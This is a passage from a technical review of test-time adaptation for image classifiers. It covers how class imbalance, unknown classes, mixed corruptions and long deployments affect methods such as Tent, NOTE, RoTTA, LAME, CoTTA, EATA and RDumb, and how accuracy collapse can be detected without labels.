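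Lowering the entropy rests on a different assumption, which Corrales and Ríos Insua call low-density separation: few inputs lie near the correct boundary between classes. If so, moving the boundary away from the inputs moves it towards the right place. The method relies on the source model to determine which class belongs on each side, so that model must still be mostly right. The method therefore fails for the reversed sensor, which leaves a perfect gap between the classes but puts the wrong class on each side.

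Stronger noise can also fill the gap between the classes. If random noise raises the standard deviation within each class from 0.3 to 1 while the centres stay at −1 and +1, the inputs form a single hump around 0. There is then no empty region where lowering the entropy could place the boundary. Even the best threshold misclassifies 16% of the inputs, and labels can't reduce this error either.

Sensor noise therefore suits adaptation when it affects all classes in much the same way, leaves them distinguishable, and doesn't make one class look like another. Mild noise usually meets these conditions, but an operator has to judge this from knowledge of the sensor.

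### How class proportions mislead normalisation

New statistics make a further assumption, that the batch contains the classes in roughly their training proportions. Suppose that the sensor is healthy but 90% of a batch belongs to the second class. The estimated mean is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Subtracting it has the same effect as moving the threshold from 0 to 0.8. An input from the second class falls below 0.8 with probability

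Φ((0.8 − 1)/0.3) = Φ(−0.67) ≈ 0.25

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About a quarter of the second class is now on the wrong side, and accuracy on the batch drops from 99.96% to 77%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes no difference, because it doesn't change the sign. The damage grows quickly as the batch becomes less balanced:

| Share of the second class | Estimated mean | Second class misclassified |
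|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.04% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 25% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

A larger batch with the same class proportions gives the same mean, so collecting more images does not help. The mean is also not enough to identify its cause, because a sensor that added 0.8 to every value would produce the same mean from a balanced batch. Subtracting 0.8 would then be right. The full set of values could distinguish the two causes, because the classes would centre on −0.2 and 1.8 if the sensor had shifted the values, and on −1 and 1 if the batch were unbalanced. However, normalisation uses only the mean and the standard deviation.

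Unbalanced batches are common when inputs arrive in time order. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that sees mostly other cars on a motorway and more pedestrians and bicycles in a city. Such batches can greatly reduce accuracy in real networks too. When the PACS images were grouped by class, new statistics with mirroring cut accuracy by 28 points.

#### Class-balanced memories

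NOTE addresses the problem with a small memory and a modified normalisation layer. The memory holds 64 images, sorted by predicted class. Once it is full, a new image from a less common class replaces a random image from the most common class. A new image from the most common class can replace only another image from that class, and the probability that it does so falls as more images from that class arrive. After every 64 inputs, NOTE uses the memory to update the normalisation statistics and take one step that lowers the entropy.

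The modified layer starts from stored statistics and corrects them separately for each image whose own statistics are far from the stored ones. If a channel has a stored mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and an image produces L responses in that channel, chance alone would shift the image's mean by about s = σ/√L. The layer ignores differences of up to 4s and corrects only for the excess. With μ = 10, σ = 2 and L = 64, s is 0.25 and the tolerance is 1. The layer therefore keeps the stored mean of 10 for an image with a mean of 10.8, but uses 12 for an image with a mean of 13.

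On CIFAR-10-C with images grouped by class over time, NOTE had an error of 21.1%, about 15 points lower than the best earlier method. On shuffled images its error was 17.6%, about the same as the best competitor's 17.8%, so the protection did not increase error there. However, Gong and colleagues put the modified layers into the network during training, so these results don't directly apply to a network supplied with ordinary batch normalisation.

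Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, deal with streams in which the conditions change as well. Their method, RoTTA, gives each class an equal share of the memory and prefers recent, confident images. Each stored image has a score

1/(1 + e^(−A/N)) + U/log C

where A is its age, N the size of the memory, U its prediction entropy and C the number of classes. Images with high scores go first. With N = 64, an image of age 128 with 5% of the maximum entropy scores 0.93, and a new image with half the maximum entropy scores 1.0, so the older image is the safer one to keep. RoTTA normalises every input with a slow moving average of the memory's statistics, which starts from the source model's values. It reduced the average error of the best competing method by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 5.5 points on CIFAR-100-C.

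Both memories sort images by pseudo-label, so they are balanced only if the predictions are mostly right. In the batch where 90% of the inputs belong to the second class, the network might already assign a quarter of these to the first class. The predicted first class would then make up 32.5% of the batch, and fewer than a third of its inputs would belong there. A memory with equal shares of each predicted class would contain only about 15% true first-class inputs. Starting from the source model's statistics lowers this risk but can't remove it when the shift is severe.

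A balanced memory also suits networks trained on balanced classes, such as those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One or two species often dominate camera-trap images, and a balanced memory would itself distort the statistics for a network trained on them.

*BP-TTA* (2026) points out that RoTTA trains only on images stored in memory, which become outdated when conditions change often. BP-TTA instead balances the incoming batch by dropping surplus images of common classes and adding stored images of rare ones.

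#### Normalisation without a batch

A network can avoid the problem by computing its statistics from one image at a time. Group normalisation does this for groups of channels, and layer normalisation for all the features together. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) finds both more stable than batch normalisation when batches are small, classes are unbalanced or shifts are mixed. However, these networks lose the easy gain from new statistics, which raised the performance of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation well above that of one with group normalisation in Schneider and colleagues' tests. Developers also have to choose the normalisation layers before training.

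Entropy minimisation can fail even when the normalisation statistics are reliable. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that plain entropy minimisation on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation reached 70.5% accuracy on one corruption but only 1.8% on another in the same test. The 2023 paper therefore adds SAR, a method that changes the entropy objective in two ways. It ignores images with high entropy, because their gradients are unreliable. On the remaining images, it looks for scale and shift parameters at which entropy stays low even if they change slightly, so that one bad update does less damage. *Adapt in the Wild* finds that the two changes together keep adaptation stable in all but a few cases, such as a vision transformer on snow and frost with unbalanced classes.

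SAR relies on the assumption that images with low-entropy predictions are the ones worth learning from. It doesn't need balanced classes to compute its statistics, but a long run of one class still shifts the parameters towards predicting that class.

#### Rewarding varied predictions

SHOT, another adaptation method, removes the trivial solution to Tent's objective, a single confident answer for every image, by rewarding variety across the batch. It maximises

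I = H(p̄) − (1/B) Σ_i H(p(x_i))

where p̄ is the average of the predictions for the B images. The second term favours confident predictions, and the first favours an even spread over the classes. Suppose there are two images and two classes. If the network gives the first image probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9), then I = 0.69 − 0.33 ≈ 0.37. If it gives (0.9, 0.1) to both, I is 0.

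The objective is sound when the batch is varied. But when both images show deer, the correct answer scores 0 and calling one a boar scores 0.37. Rewarding variety therefore encourages mistakes on a stream grouped by class. An operator would need to know the true class proportions to set a better target than an even spread.

#### Correcting only the outputs

Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, leave the network unchanged and correct its predictions. Their method, LAME, assumes that images with similar features usually share a label. If q_ic is the network's probability of class c for image i, the corrected probability r_ic is proportional to

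q_ic exp(Σ_j w_ij r_jc)

where w_ij is the similarity between images i and j. LAME repeats this calculation until the values settle.

Suppose the network gives an image probabilities of 0.4 for "deer" and 0.6 for "boar", and the batch contains two similar images, each with a weight of 1. The network gives both of these a probability of 0.75 for "deer". The support is then 1.5 for "deer" and 0.5 for "boar", so the first update gives 0.4 × e^1.5 ≈ 1.79 for "deer" and 0.6 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.99 for "boar". After normalisation, the probability of "deer" rises to 0.64, which changes the prediction from "boar" to "deer".

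A run of similar images misleads normalisation but helps LAME. On streams grouped by class or by video, LAME raised accuracy by 6.7 points on average. On ordinary shuffled streams it didn't improve accuracy, and at worst lowered it by about half a point. LAME can't repair an error that similar images share. If fog makes the network call every deer a boar, the similar images all have the same wrong label, so comparing them won't correct it.

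Boudiaf and colleagues compared the methods on seven streams, four shuffled and three grouped. They chose each method's settings once, using one ResNet-50 on separate streams, and kept those settings for two other ResNet-50s that were trained differently. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Original ResNet-50 | Second version | Self-supervised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 52.1% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
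| New statistics | 49.3% | 50.4% | 41.1% |
| Tent | 49.7% | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| SHOT's objective | 52.1% | 50.8% | 47.6% |
| LAME | 55.7% | 57.7% | 51.5% |

LAME was the only method that clearly beat the unadapted network. Tuning the settings for each stream would have helped the other methods, but that tuning needs labels. The averages also depend on which streams were chosen. A camera whose images have heavy noise and a steady mix of classes would gain more from new statistics.

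LAME uses class proportions, whereas NOTE and RoTTA are designed to cancel their effect. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) combine the two ideas in *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios*. They adapt the network on a balanced memory, so that temporary imbalances don't distort its parameters, and then adjust its outputs to the classes that are currently common.

### Inputs from unknown classes

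So far every input has belonged to one of the network's classes. A wildlife camera may also photograph a species outside those classes, and a label-free method has no direct way to distinguish an unfamiliar animal from a familiar one in bad light. The network's predictions may have high entropy in both cases. Lowering that entropy is useful for the familiar animal, but for the unfamiliar one it only makes the network assign a higher probability to a wrong answer.

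*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested several methods on batches in which half the images came from CIFAR-10-C and half were corrupted photographs of house numbers. A network should classify the CIFAR-10-C images and reject the house numbers. SoTTA adapts only to confident predictions. OSTTA leaves out images whose confidence falls as the network adapts. UniEnt lowers the entropy of its predictions on images that seem to belong to known classes and raises it on the rest.

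The AUC in the table measures how well confidence separates known from unknown images. The last two columns use an entropy threshold that balances the two goals, and rejecting a known image counts as an error.

| Method | Known images correct, no rejection | AUC | Known images correct, with rejection | Unknown images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.78 | | |
| Tent | 85.3% | 0.70 | 70.2% | 59.8% |
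| SoTTA | 86.3% | 0.68 | 73.0% | 44.0% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 0.74 | 69.4% | 65.2% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 0.87 | 65.2% | 89.5% |

Tent made the network better at classifying known images but worse at recognising unknown ones, and a test with only known classes would have shown just the improvement. UniEnt rejected most of the house numbers, but at that threshold it also lost about 19 points on the known images. The filters that the methods use to protect their updates were often weak. OSTTA's filter caught 53% of the house numbers and SAR's only 9%, though SAR ran here on batch normalisation, which it was not designed for.

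Part of the difficulty comes from the usual output layer, which forces the class probabilities to add up to 1. Li and Shelhamer replaced it with a separate probability for each class, so that all of them can be low at once. This raised Tent's AUC from 0.70 to 0.83 and barely changed its accuracy on known images (85.1%). Developers have to make the change before deployment, because the last layer needs further training on the original data.

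Results were much worse on ImageNet-C, where the unknown images showed objects outside ImageNet's classes but related to them, and the researchers did not reset the networks between corruptions. For ResNet-50 networks, the AUC stayed between 0.39 and 0.54 with every method, close to guessing. As the share of unknown images rose from 25% to 75%, OSTTA's accuracy on known images fell from 40.1% to 35.0%, still far above the unadapted network's 18.2%. SAR's accuracy fell from 29.6% to 18.4% with batch normalisation and from 35.3% to 28.7% with group normalisation. It stayed near 55% with layer normalisation, but that network was a vision transformer, so the normalisation layers alone may not explain the difference.

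### Several shifts at once

A server that handles images from many cameras may receive fog, noise and blur in the same batch. New normalization statistics hardly help then, because the images have no common change to correct. The results on shuffled ImageNet-C corruptions showed this. Updates to the scale and shift parameters can also conflict. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran Tent separately on each of the 15 corruptions and compared the directions the parameters moved. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. One corruption had a similarity close to 0 with some of the others.

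MoETTA gives the network several alternative corrections. Each layer normalisation keeps its original scale and shift parameters and adds one of several small sets of adjustments, called experts. A router, a single linear layer, uses the average features of an image to select the expert, without any label for the image's corruption. Training adjusts the router and the experts together to lower the entropy of the more confident predictions.

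Without further pressure, the router could send every image to one expert. MoETTA therefore adds the penalty

N Σ F_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, F_i the share of the batch that goes to expert i and P_i the average probability that the router gives it. With two experts and equal use, the penalty is 1. If every image goes to the first expert with a probability of 0.9, it is 1.8.

The table shows the accuracy of a vision transformer at the highest severity. The broader mixture adds drawings, artistic renditions and photographs chosen to be difficult.

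| Method | 15 corruptions mixed | Broader mixture |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% | 54.2% |
| Tent | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| MoETTA | 67.2% | 65.1% |

Tent alone achieved about two thirds of the gain with one shared set of parameters. The corruptions have a good deal in common, with an average similarity of 0.69, and layer normalisation has no batch statistics for the mixture to spoil. The experts add 4 points but need careful balancing. Without the penalty, accuracy on the mixed corruptions fell to 26.3%, less than half that of the unadapted network. When Fan and colleagues removed the experts and kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 22.4%, far below Tent. This suggests that the other settings suit only the complete method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the experts' contribution.

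## Does adaptation stay stable over a long deployment?

Most of the tests described so far gave a method one corruption or one mixture of corruptions, then reset the network to the source model before the next test. A camera in use has no such resets. If its network keeps every update, the model that classifies today's images is the result of thousands of earlier updates, none of them checked against a label. Researchers call it collapse when an adapting model's accuracy falls below that of the source model.

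Tent can collapse within a single pass through a benchmark. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran it on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in sequence, at the highest severity and without resets. On the first corruption its error was 37.2%, lower than the 42.1% from updating only the normalisation statistics. By the last corruption its error was 90.4%, compared with 41.2% for both the source model and the statistics-only method.

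### How errors build up

Lowering the entropy of a wrong prediction makes it more confident, and the updated parameters then affect every later image. Whether a small error grows or shrinks depends partly on how clear the predictions are.

For example, a network with two classes might give two inputs scores of 1 and −1, so that each predicted class has a probability of 73%. If earlier mistakes have left the shift parameter β slightly too high, at 0.1, the scores become 1.1 and −0.9. As in the earlier example, each input pushes β by s p(1 − p), which is 0.206 for the first input and −0.185 for the second. The average is positive, so the next step raises β again. If only β changes, this continues until the network assigns both inputs to the same class.

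With scores of 3 and −3, the same error in β produces pushes of 0.128 and −0.143, which together move β back towards zero. In this simplified case, the error shrinks when predictions are clear and grows when they are uncertain, as they often are under heavy corruption. The change happens at a score of about 1.54, or a confidence of 82%.

Adaptation can also help at first and do harm later. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reproduced this with a tiny classifier that separates two clouds of points. They rotated the points slightly, added noise and ran Tent for 60,000 steps. With moderate noise, accuracy rose and stayed high. With stronger noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, accuracy rose and then fell. Noise spreads the points out, so a classifier that relies on the noisy direction also makes confident predictions. Tent moved past the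 good solution towards a classifier of this kind.

In a large network, predictions narrow to a few classes. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked ten ImageNet classes in a stream where all classes were equally common. ETA, which lowers entropy only on selected images, predicted a wide range of classes at first but eventually none of those ten.

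*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* distinguishes this build-up of errors from forgetting, the loss of what the source model had learned. Tent showed both problems in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022). After three ImageNet-C corruptions without a reset, its accuracy fell rapidly towards 0% on both corrupted and clean images, so a return to clear conditions would not restore it.

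### CoTTA and EATA

Two methods from 2022 tried to prevent collapse in different ways. CoTTA, from Wang, Fink and colleagues, makes the pseudo-labels more reliable and keeps restoring parts of the source model. It starts with two copies of that model, a student and a teacher, and handles each batch as follows:

1. The teacher classifies the images. Where the source model has low confidence, CoTTA averages the teacher's probabilities over 32 randomly altered versions of the image.
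2. The student trains on these probabilities as pseudo-labels. All its parameters can change, not only the scale and shift parameters.
3. The teacher moves slightly towards the student: θ_T ← αθ_T + (1 − α)θ_S, where θ_T and θ_S are their parameters and α is usually 0.999.
4. Each of the student's parameters returns to its source value with a small probability, which was 1% in the CIFAR experiments.

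The teacher also makes the final predictions. Because it averages many past versions of the student, one bad update hardly affects it. Random restoration lets a parameter drift for only about 100 batches, on average, before resetting it.

On a continuous run through CIFAR-10-C, Tent had an average error of 20.7%. CoTTA's averaged teacher reduced this to 18.3%, adding the altered versions reduced it to 17.4%, and adding random restoration reduced it to 16.2%. CoTTA also remained stable when Wang, Fink and colleagues showed a network photographs of streets in fog, night, rain and snow, repeating the sequence ten times. The network had to label every pixel and was scored on the overlap between predicted and correct areas. CoTTA's score at night was 41.2% in the first round and 41.0% in the last, while Tent's fell from 40.2% to 29.8%.

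EATA, from Niu, Wu and colleagues, keeps Tent's objective but restricts it. (It is unrelated to EATTA, which requests labels.) It adds a penalty to ETA, which filters the images in two ways:

- It ignores an image if its prediction entropy E exceeds E₀ = 0.4 log C, where C is the number of classes. The remaining images receive a weight of e^(E₀ − E), so confident predictions count for more. With 1,000 classes, E₀ is 2.76, and an image with an entropy of 0.76 has a weight of about 7.4.
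- It also ignores an image if the prediction closely resembles the average of earlier predictions, because such an image would add little new information.

The penalty discourages the network from leaving the source model:

λ Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i is a scale or shift parameter, θ_i⁰ is its source value, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The weight ω_i measures how strongly the parameter affects the network's predictions on images that resemble the training data. EATA estimates ω_i once, from the squared gradients on 2,000 such images, using the source model's predictions as labels.

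On ImageNet-C, EATA's filters lowered the error on strong Gaussian noise to 65.0%, from 71.6% with Tent. The penalty barely improved accuracy on corrupted images but preserved it on clean ones. Over all 15 corruptions, EATA's average error was 52.0% without resets and 52.2% with a reset before each corruption, so running it without resets seemed safe.

### RDumb

Press and colleagues doubted that existing tests were long enough to show whether adaptation stays stable. The usual test joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5 into a sequence of 750,000 images. That sequence also jumps between easy and hard corruptions, so accuracy may fall because the next corruption is harder rather than because of the adaptation.

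They built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with streams of 7.5 million images. Each image has two corruptions. As one fades, the other grows stronger, in steps of a quarter of a severity level. To keep the difficulty constant, they measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for every combination of corruptions and strengths, then chose sequences of combinations that kept accuracy near 34% for the easy level, 17% for the medium level and 2% for the hard level. Each difficulty level has nine streams, which differ in the order of the corruptions and the speed of change.

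They also proposed a deliberately simple method, RDumb, which runs ETA and resets the network to the source model after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. They chose this interval using the four corruptions that ImageNet-C sets aside for tuning, where accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Frequent resets waste some of the adaptation, but ETA needs only about 200 batches to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption, so resetting every 1,000 batches loses little accuracy.

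The table shows accuracy with a ResNet-50. The last column averages the four benchmarks shown and a fifth, whose corruptions depend on distances in the scene.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% | 20.5% |
| New statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% | 28.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 9.2% |
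| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% | 19.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% | 35.5% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% | 37.9% |

CoTTA appeared stable on the shorter sequence but collapsed on all three levels of CCC, despite its weight-averaged teacher and random restoration of its original weights. ETA had the second-best result on the shorter sequence but was close to chance accuracy on the medium level of CCC.

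Recomputing the normalization statistics for each batch beat the source model on every benchmark. The method keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so any harm, for example from unusual class proportions, ends with that batch. Over long streams it was more accurate than Tent and CoTTA, which train the network. RDumb and EATA, which also train the network, beat it by an average of 9.0 and 6.6 points, but these gains are smaller than those seen in short tests.

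EATA was the only earlier method with gradient updates that stayed above the source model throughout the table, but it did worse than the source model with a vision transformer. On the medium level of CCC, the unadapted transformer was right on 42.0% of images, EATA on 38.5% and RDumb on 50.2%. On the shorter sequence, EATA had been better than the source model, at 44.4% against 40.1%. When Press and colleagues doubled the strength of EATA's penalty on parameter movement, accuracy fell to 16.5%. They also found, in an experiment with a ResNet-50, that the parameters became conspicuously large only after accuracy had collapsed, so such a penalty may act too late.

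Resetting the network removes old errors, but it doesn't guarantee stable accuracy either, because the network can still get worse between resets. With one small transformer on the hard level, RDumb's accuracy was 8.0%, below the source model's 9.3%.

### Resetting only when needed

Many more methods have appeared since then. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey from July 2026, sorts them into three families. Some change the training objective or restore old parameters, some update only selected parts of the network, and others add components such as a teacher, small trainable modules or adjustable tokens at the input. The survey attributes the reliable gains in the first family to combining self-training with explicit protection against forgetting. Each family has weaknesses. Confidence becomes unreliable under severe shifts, a teacher needs extra memory and can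 be wrong, and many add-on modules require training on the original data before deployment.

Lim and colleagues, whose paper appeared in March 2026, kept the idea of resetting but objected to the fixed timetable. A full reset every 1,000 batches discards useful adaptation when nothing is wrong, and may come too late when something is. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset, measures how concentrated the predictions are in each batch:

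C_t = Σ p_c log p_c

The p_c are the class probabilities computed from the network's raw scores after averaging them over the batch. C_t is a negative entropy, so it rises towards zero as the predictions narrow to one class. When C_t exceeds its moving average, the method resets part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first. The further C_t is above the average, the more layers return to their source values. A penalty then pulls the parameters that mattered most for earlier conditions towards their previously learned values.

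Adding this to ROID, which continually blends the adapted parameters with the source model's, gave the highest average accuracy on CCC with a ResNet-50. The table compares the combination with ROID alone and with fixed resets.

| Method | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.88% | 40.47% | 12.48% |
| ROID with resets at fixed intervals | 49.69% | 40.05% | 15.41% |
| ROID with adaptive and selective resets | 51.41% | 42.80% | 22.21% |

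The improvement in accuracy from 15.41% to 22.21% is large in relative terms, but a classifier that is wrong on more than three quarters of its images is still of little use to most operators. The gain over ROID was 1.5 points on the easy level, where the network is right about half the time. The researchers chose the method's settings on a small part of a separate hard-level stream, which may favour the method on that level.

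The case for resetting on a flexible schedule is stronger when conditions change irregularly. In a variant of the hard level, each condition lasted 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches at random. On one set of these streams, ROID reached 16.51% accuracy, compared with 15.99% when fixed resets were added and 21.56% with adaptive resets. A run of images from one class can concentrate the predictions and trigger an unnecessary adaptive reset. But when Lim and colleagues made such resets more frequent in a test on the joined ImageNet-C sequence, accuracy improved, so unnecessary resets may do little harm.

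### A teacher that never changes

CoTTA made averaged teachers popular, and many later methods use one. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, showed in September that such teachers delay the build-up of errors without stopping it. After n updates, the teacher's parameters are

θ_T,n = αⁿ θ₀ + (1 − α) Σ αⁿ⁻ⁱ θ_S,i

where θ₀ stands for the source model's parameters, θ_S,i for the student's after update i, and the sum runs over all n updates. With α = 0.999, the source model has a weight of 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher is an average of students that learned from its own earlier mistakes, and it passes those mistakes on as new pseudo-labels.

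Setting α to 1 breaks this loop. The teacher permanently keeps the source model's learned parameters, although in networks with batch normalisation it still uses current statistics. Its pseudo-labels still contain errors, but training the student on them no longer adds errors to later pseudo-labels. The student can still learn something the teacher has not learned, because the two receive differently altered versions of an image and the student has to give consistent predictions.

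To isolate the effect, Sójka and colleagues removed every other safeguard and compared the two kinds of teacher. The student either copies the teacher's probabilities (the consistency objective) or learns to give two versions of the same image similar features and different images dissimilar ones (the contrastive objective). The table shows the student's accuracy on the usual ImageNet-C sequence, on 20 repetitions of it, and on CCC.

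| Objective | Teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | None | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Consistency | Averaged | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency | Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive | Averaged | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

After one pass, the choice of teacher hardly matters. Over long streams, only the fixed teacher keeps the student well above the source model.

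The researchers then changed the teacher in four complete methods, including CoTTA and RoTTA, and tested them on five long streams with batches of 10 and 64. With averaged teachers, accuracy fell at least one point below the source model's in 21 of 40 tests. With fixed teachers, it fell that far in three, all with batches of 10. Among images that the source model classified correctly, the share that the adapted network got wrong grew over time in most tests with averaged teachers but stayed level when the teachers were fixed.

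Learning is slower with a fixed teacher. On 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C with batches of 64, ordinary CoTTA reached 52.8%, the best result of any method, but only 35.4% when its teacher was fixed. The advantage of a moving teacher may be temporary, though. A version of CoTTA that updates its teacher even more slowly (α = 0.9999) was ahead of the fixed teacher after 20 repetitions but far behind it after 100.

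Simpler methods also compete well with fixed teachers. Averaged over the five streams with batches of 64, the four methods with fixed teachers scored between 44.5% and 50.4%. New statistics alone scored 46.4%, better than three of them, and RDumb, which resets the model periodically, scored 53.3%. A fixed teacher repairs methods that depend on one, but these results give an operator little reason to choose such a method over periodic resets.

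### Why short tests miss collapse

The usual ImageNet-C sequence has 5,000 images for each of 15 corruptions, or about 1,170 batches of 64 in total. An averaged teacher with α = 0.999 still gives the source model a weight of 31% at the end, so the test stops before the source model's stabilizing effect has worn off. Averaging results over the whole sequence can also hide a decline, because good early results offset bad later ones.

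For judging stability, the length of a deployment should be measured in updates rather than days. A video camera that adapts to 30 frames a second processes 7.5 million images in less than three days, while a device that takes 10,000 images a day needs about two years. A method that remains stable over the shorter sequence of 750,000 images has shown stability for only about seven hours of video at 30 frames a second.

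Tests on small images can also mislead. Tent did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C in Press and colleagues' tests, even after 100 million images, and Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches. But in Sójka and colleagues' experiments, Tent averaged 20.1% accuracy over 20 passes through the same benchmark, against 56.5% for the source model. Different settings may explain the conflict. Over the same 20 passes, a learning rate ten times higher cut CoTTA's accuracy from 56.0% to 10.3%, about the level of guessing. Implementation also matters. EATA scored 8.7% on the hard level of CCC in Press and colleagues' tests but 0.82%, below the source model, when Lim and colleagues ran it.

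Even CCC differs from a real deployment in important ways. It draws its images from 50,000 photographs, so each one returns about 150 times with different crops and corruptions. The corruptions are artificial, and the stream never includes a long run of clean images. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* lists other patterns that a deployed network may face at the same time: conditions that return, conditions that last for irregular periods, and images that arrive grouped by class.

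A more decisive test would use a year or more of images from several real cameras, in their original order and without repeats. Researchers would choose each method's settings on other cameras and label a random sample of images from every week, for scoring only. They would compare each method's average and worst-week results with those of the source model, new statistics and periodic resets. A method that keeps its updates would have to beat resets on both measures to justify the added risk.

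Such a test could expose a collapse, but no finite stream can show that a method will stay stable indefinitely. The slow version of CoTTA did better than a fixed teacher for 20 repetitions before it fell behind. Resets limit how long an error can last if the interval suits the device. A wildlife camera that takes ten pictures a day would need more than 17 years to reach RDumb's first reset.

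## Can harmful adaptation be detected without labels?

Rising prediction entropy can warn an operator that an unadapted network is losing accuracy. Tent removes this warning because it adapts the network by minimising entropy, which can fall even when the predictions are wrong. Boudiaf and colleagues minimised entropy at three learning rates on streams grouped by class. Accuracy collapsed at two of the rates, but the collapse could not be detected from the entropy curves.

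*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between a network's average confidence and its accuracy. The gap averaged 17 points when Tent adapted to each corruption in CIFAR-100-C separately, but was 58 points when it ran through all 15 corruptions without a reset.

Confidence can also mislead when a model has not collapsed. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) reports that, at the highest severity of CIFAR-100-C, earlier adaptation methods had calibration errors of 18.00% for a vision transformer and 14.70% for CLIP. The paper's method reduced these to 9.53% and 5.77%. Before deployment, it trains small add-on modules that bring the features of corrupted images closer to those of cleaner ones. After deployment, it adjusts only the strength of these corrections.

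Unlabelled inputs can't establish accuracy on their own, so every detector has to assume something about how errors show up in a network's outputs.

### A sequential test for rising error

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm to tell an operator when to take an adapting model offline and retrain it. It tracks the running risk

R̄_t = (1/t) Σ R_k(p_k)

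where p_k is the model after k updates, R_k(p_k) is its error rate on the data at step k, and the sum runs over the first t steps. The alarm should sound if this average exceeds the source model's error rate in the original conditions by more than a set tolerance, which was 5 percentage points in most of the experiments.

#### The loss proxy

Measuring an error rate takes labels, so the method uses a loss proxy instead. This is a number that depends only on the input and the model and tends to be higher when the prediction is wrong. Schirmer and colleagues use

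u = 1 − (highest class probability)

and flag a prediction as doubtful if u exceeds a threshold λ. They choose λ with 1,000 labelled images from the original conditions, taking the value that best separates wrong predictions from right ones.

Tent lowers u over time, so a fixed threshold λ would flag fewer and fewer predictions. The method therefore chooses a new λ after each update by running the adapted model on the same labelled images. With batches of 32, it processes about 31 stored images for every new one. Using only 100 labelled images worked nearly as well, with a slight delay when the shift was gradual.

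#### The lower bound

The error rate has an exact breakdown:

P(wrong) = P(flagged) − P(flagged but correct) + P(not flagged but wrong)

The device can count the flagged predictions, but the other two terms depend on labels. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the share of predictions that are flagged but correct, averaged over the stream, is no larger than it was in the original conditions plus the share that are not flagged but wrong. It follows that

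R̄_t ≥ (1/t) Σ P_k(flagged) − P₀(flagged but correct)

where P_k refers to the data at step k and P₀ to the original conditions. The right-hand side needs no labels from the new conditions.

Suppose that 5% of predictions were flagged but correct in the original conditions. The table shows three possible streams.

| Flagged | Flagged but correct | Not flagged but wrong | Actual error | Lower bound |
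|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 9% | 37% | 35% |
| 40% | 25% | 3% | 18% | 35% |
| 6% | 3% | 50% | 53% | 1% |

In the first stream, the assumption holds and the bound is close to the actual error. In the second, the assumption fails because the model assigns low confidence to too many correct predictions, and the operator may retrain a model that was working acceptably. In the third, the assumption holds, but the model makes most of its mistakes with high confidence, so the bound is far too low and no alarm sounds. The method limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee detection of harm. With the reversed sensor described earlier, the model's confidence would be as high as before and no alarm would sound.

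#### Limiting false alarms on an endless stream

Checking a stream repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 100 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use a confidence sequence, which gives a lower limit L_t at every step. With a chosen probability, all these limits are valid at once, however long the stream runs. The alarm sounds when

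L_t > U + ε

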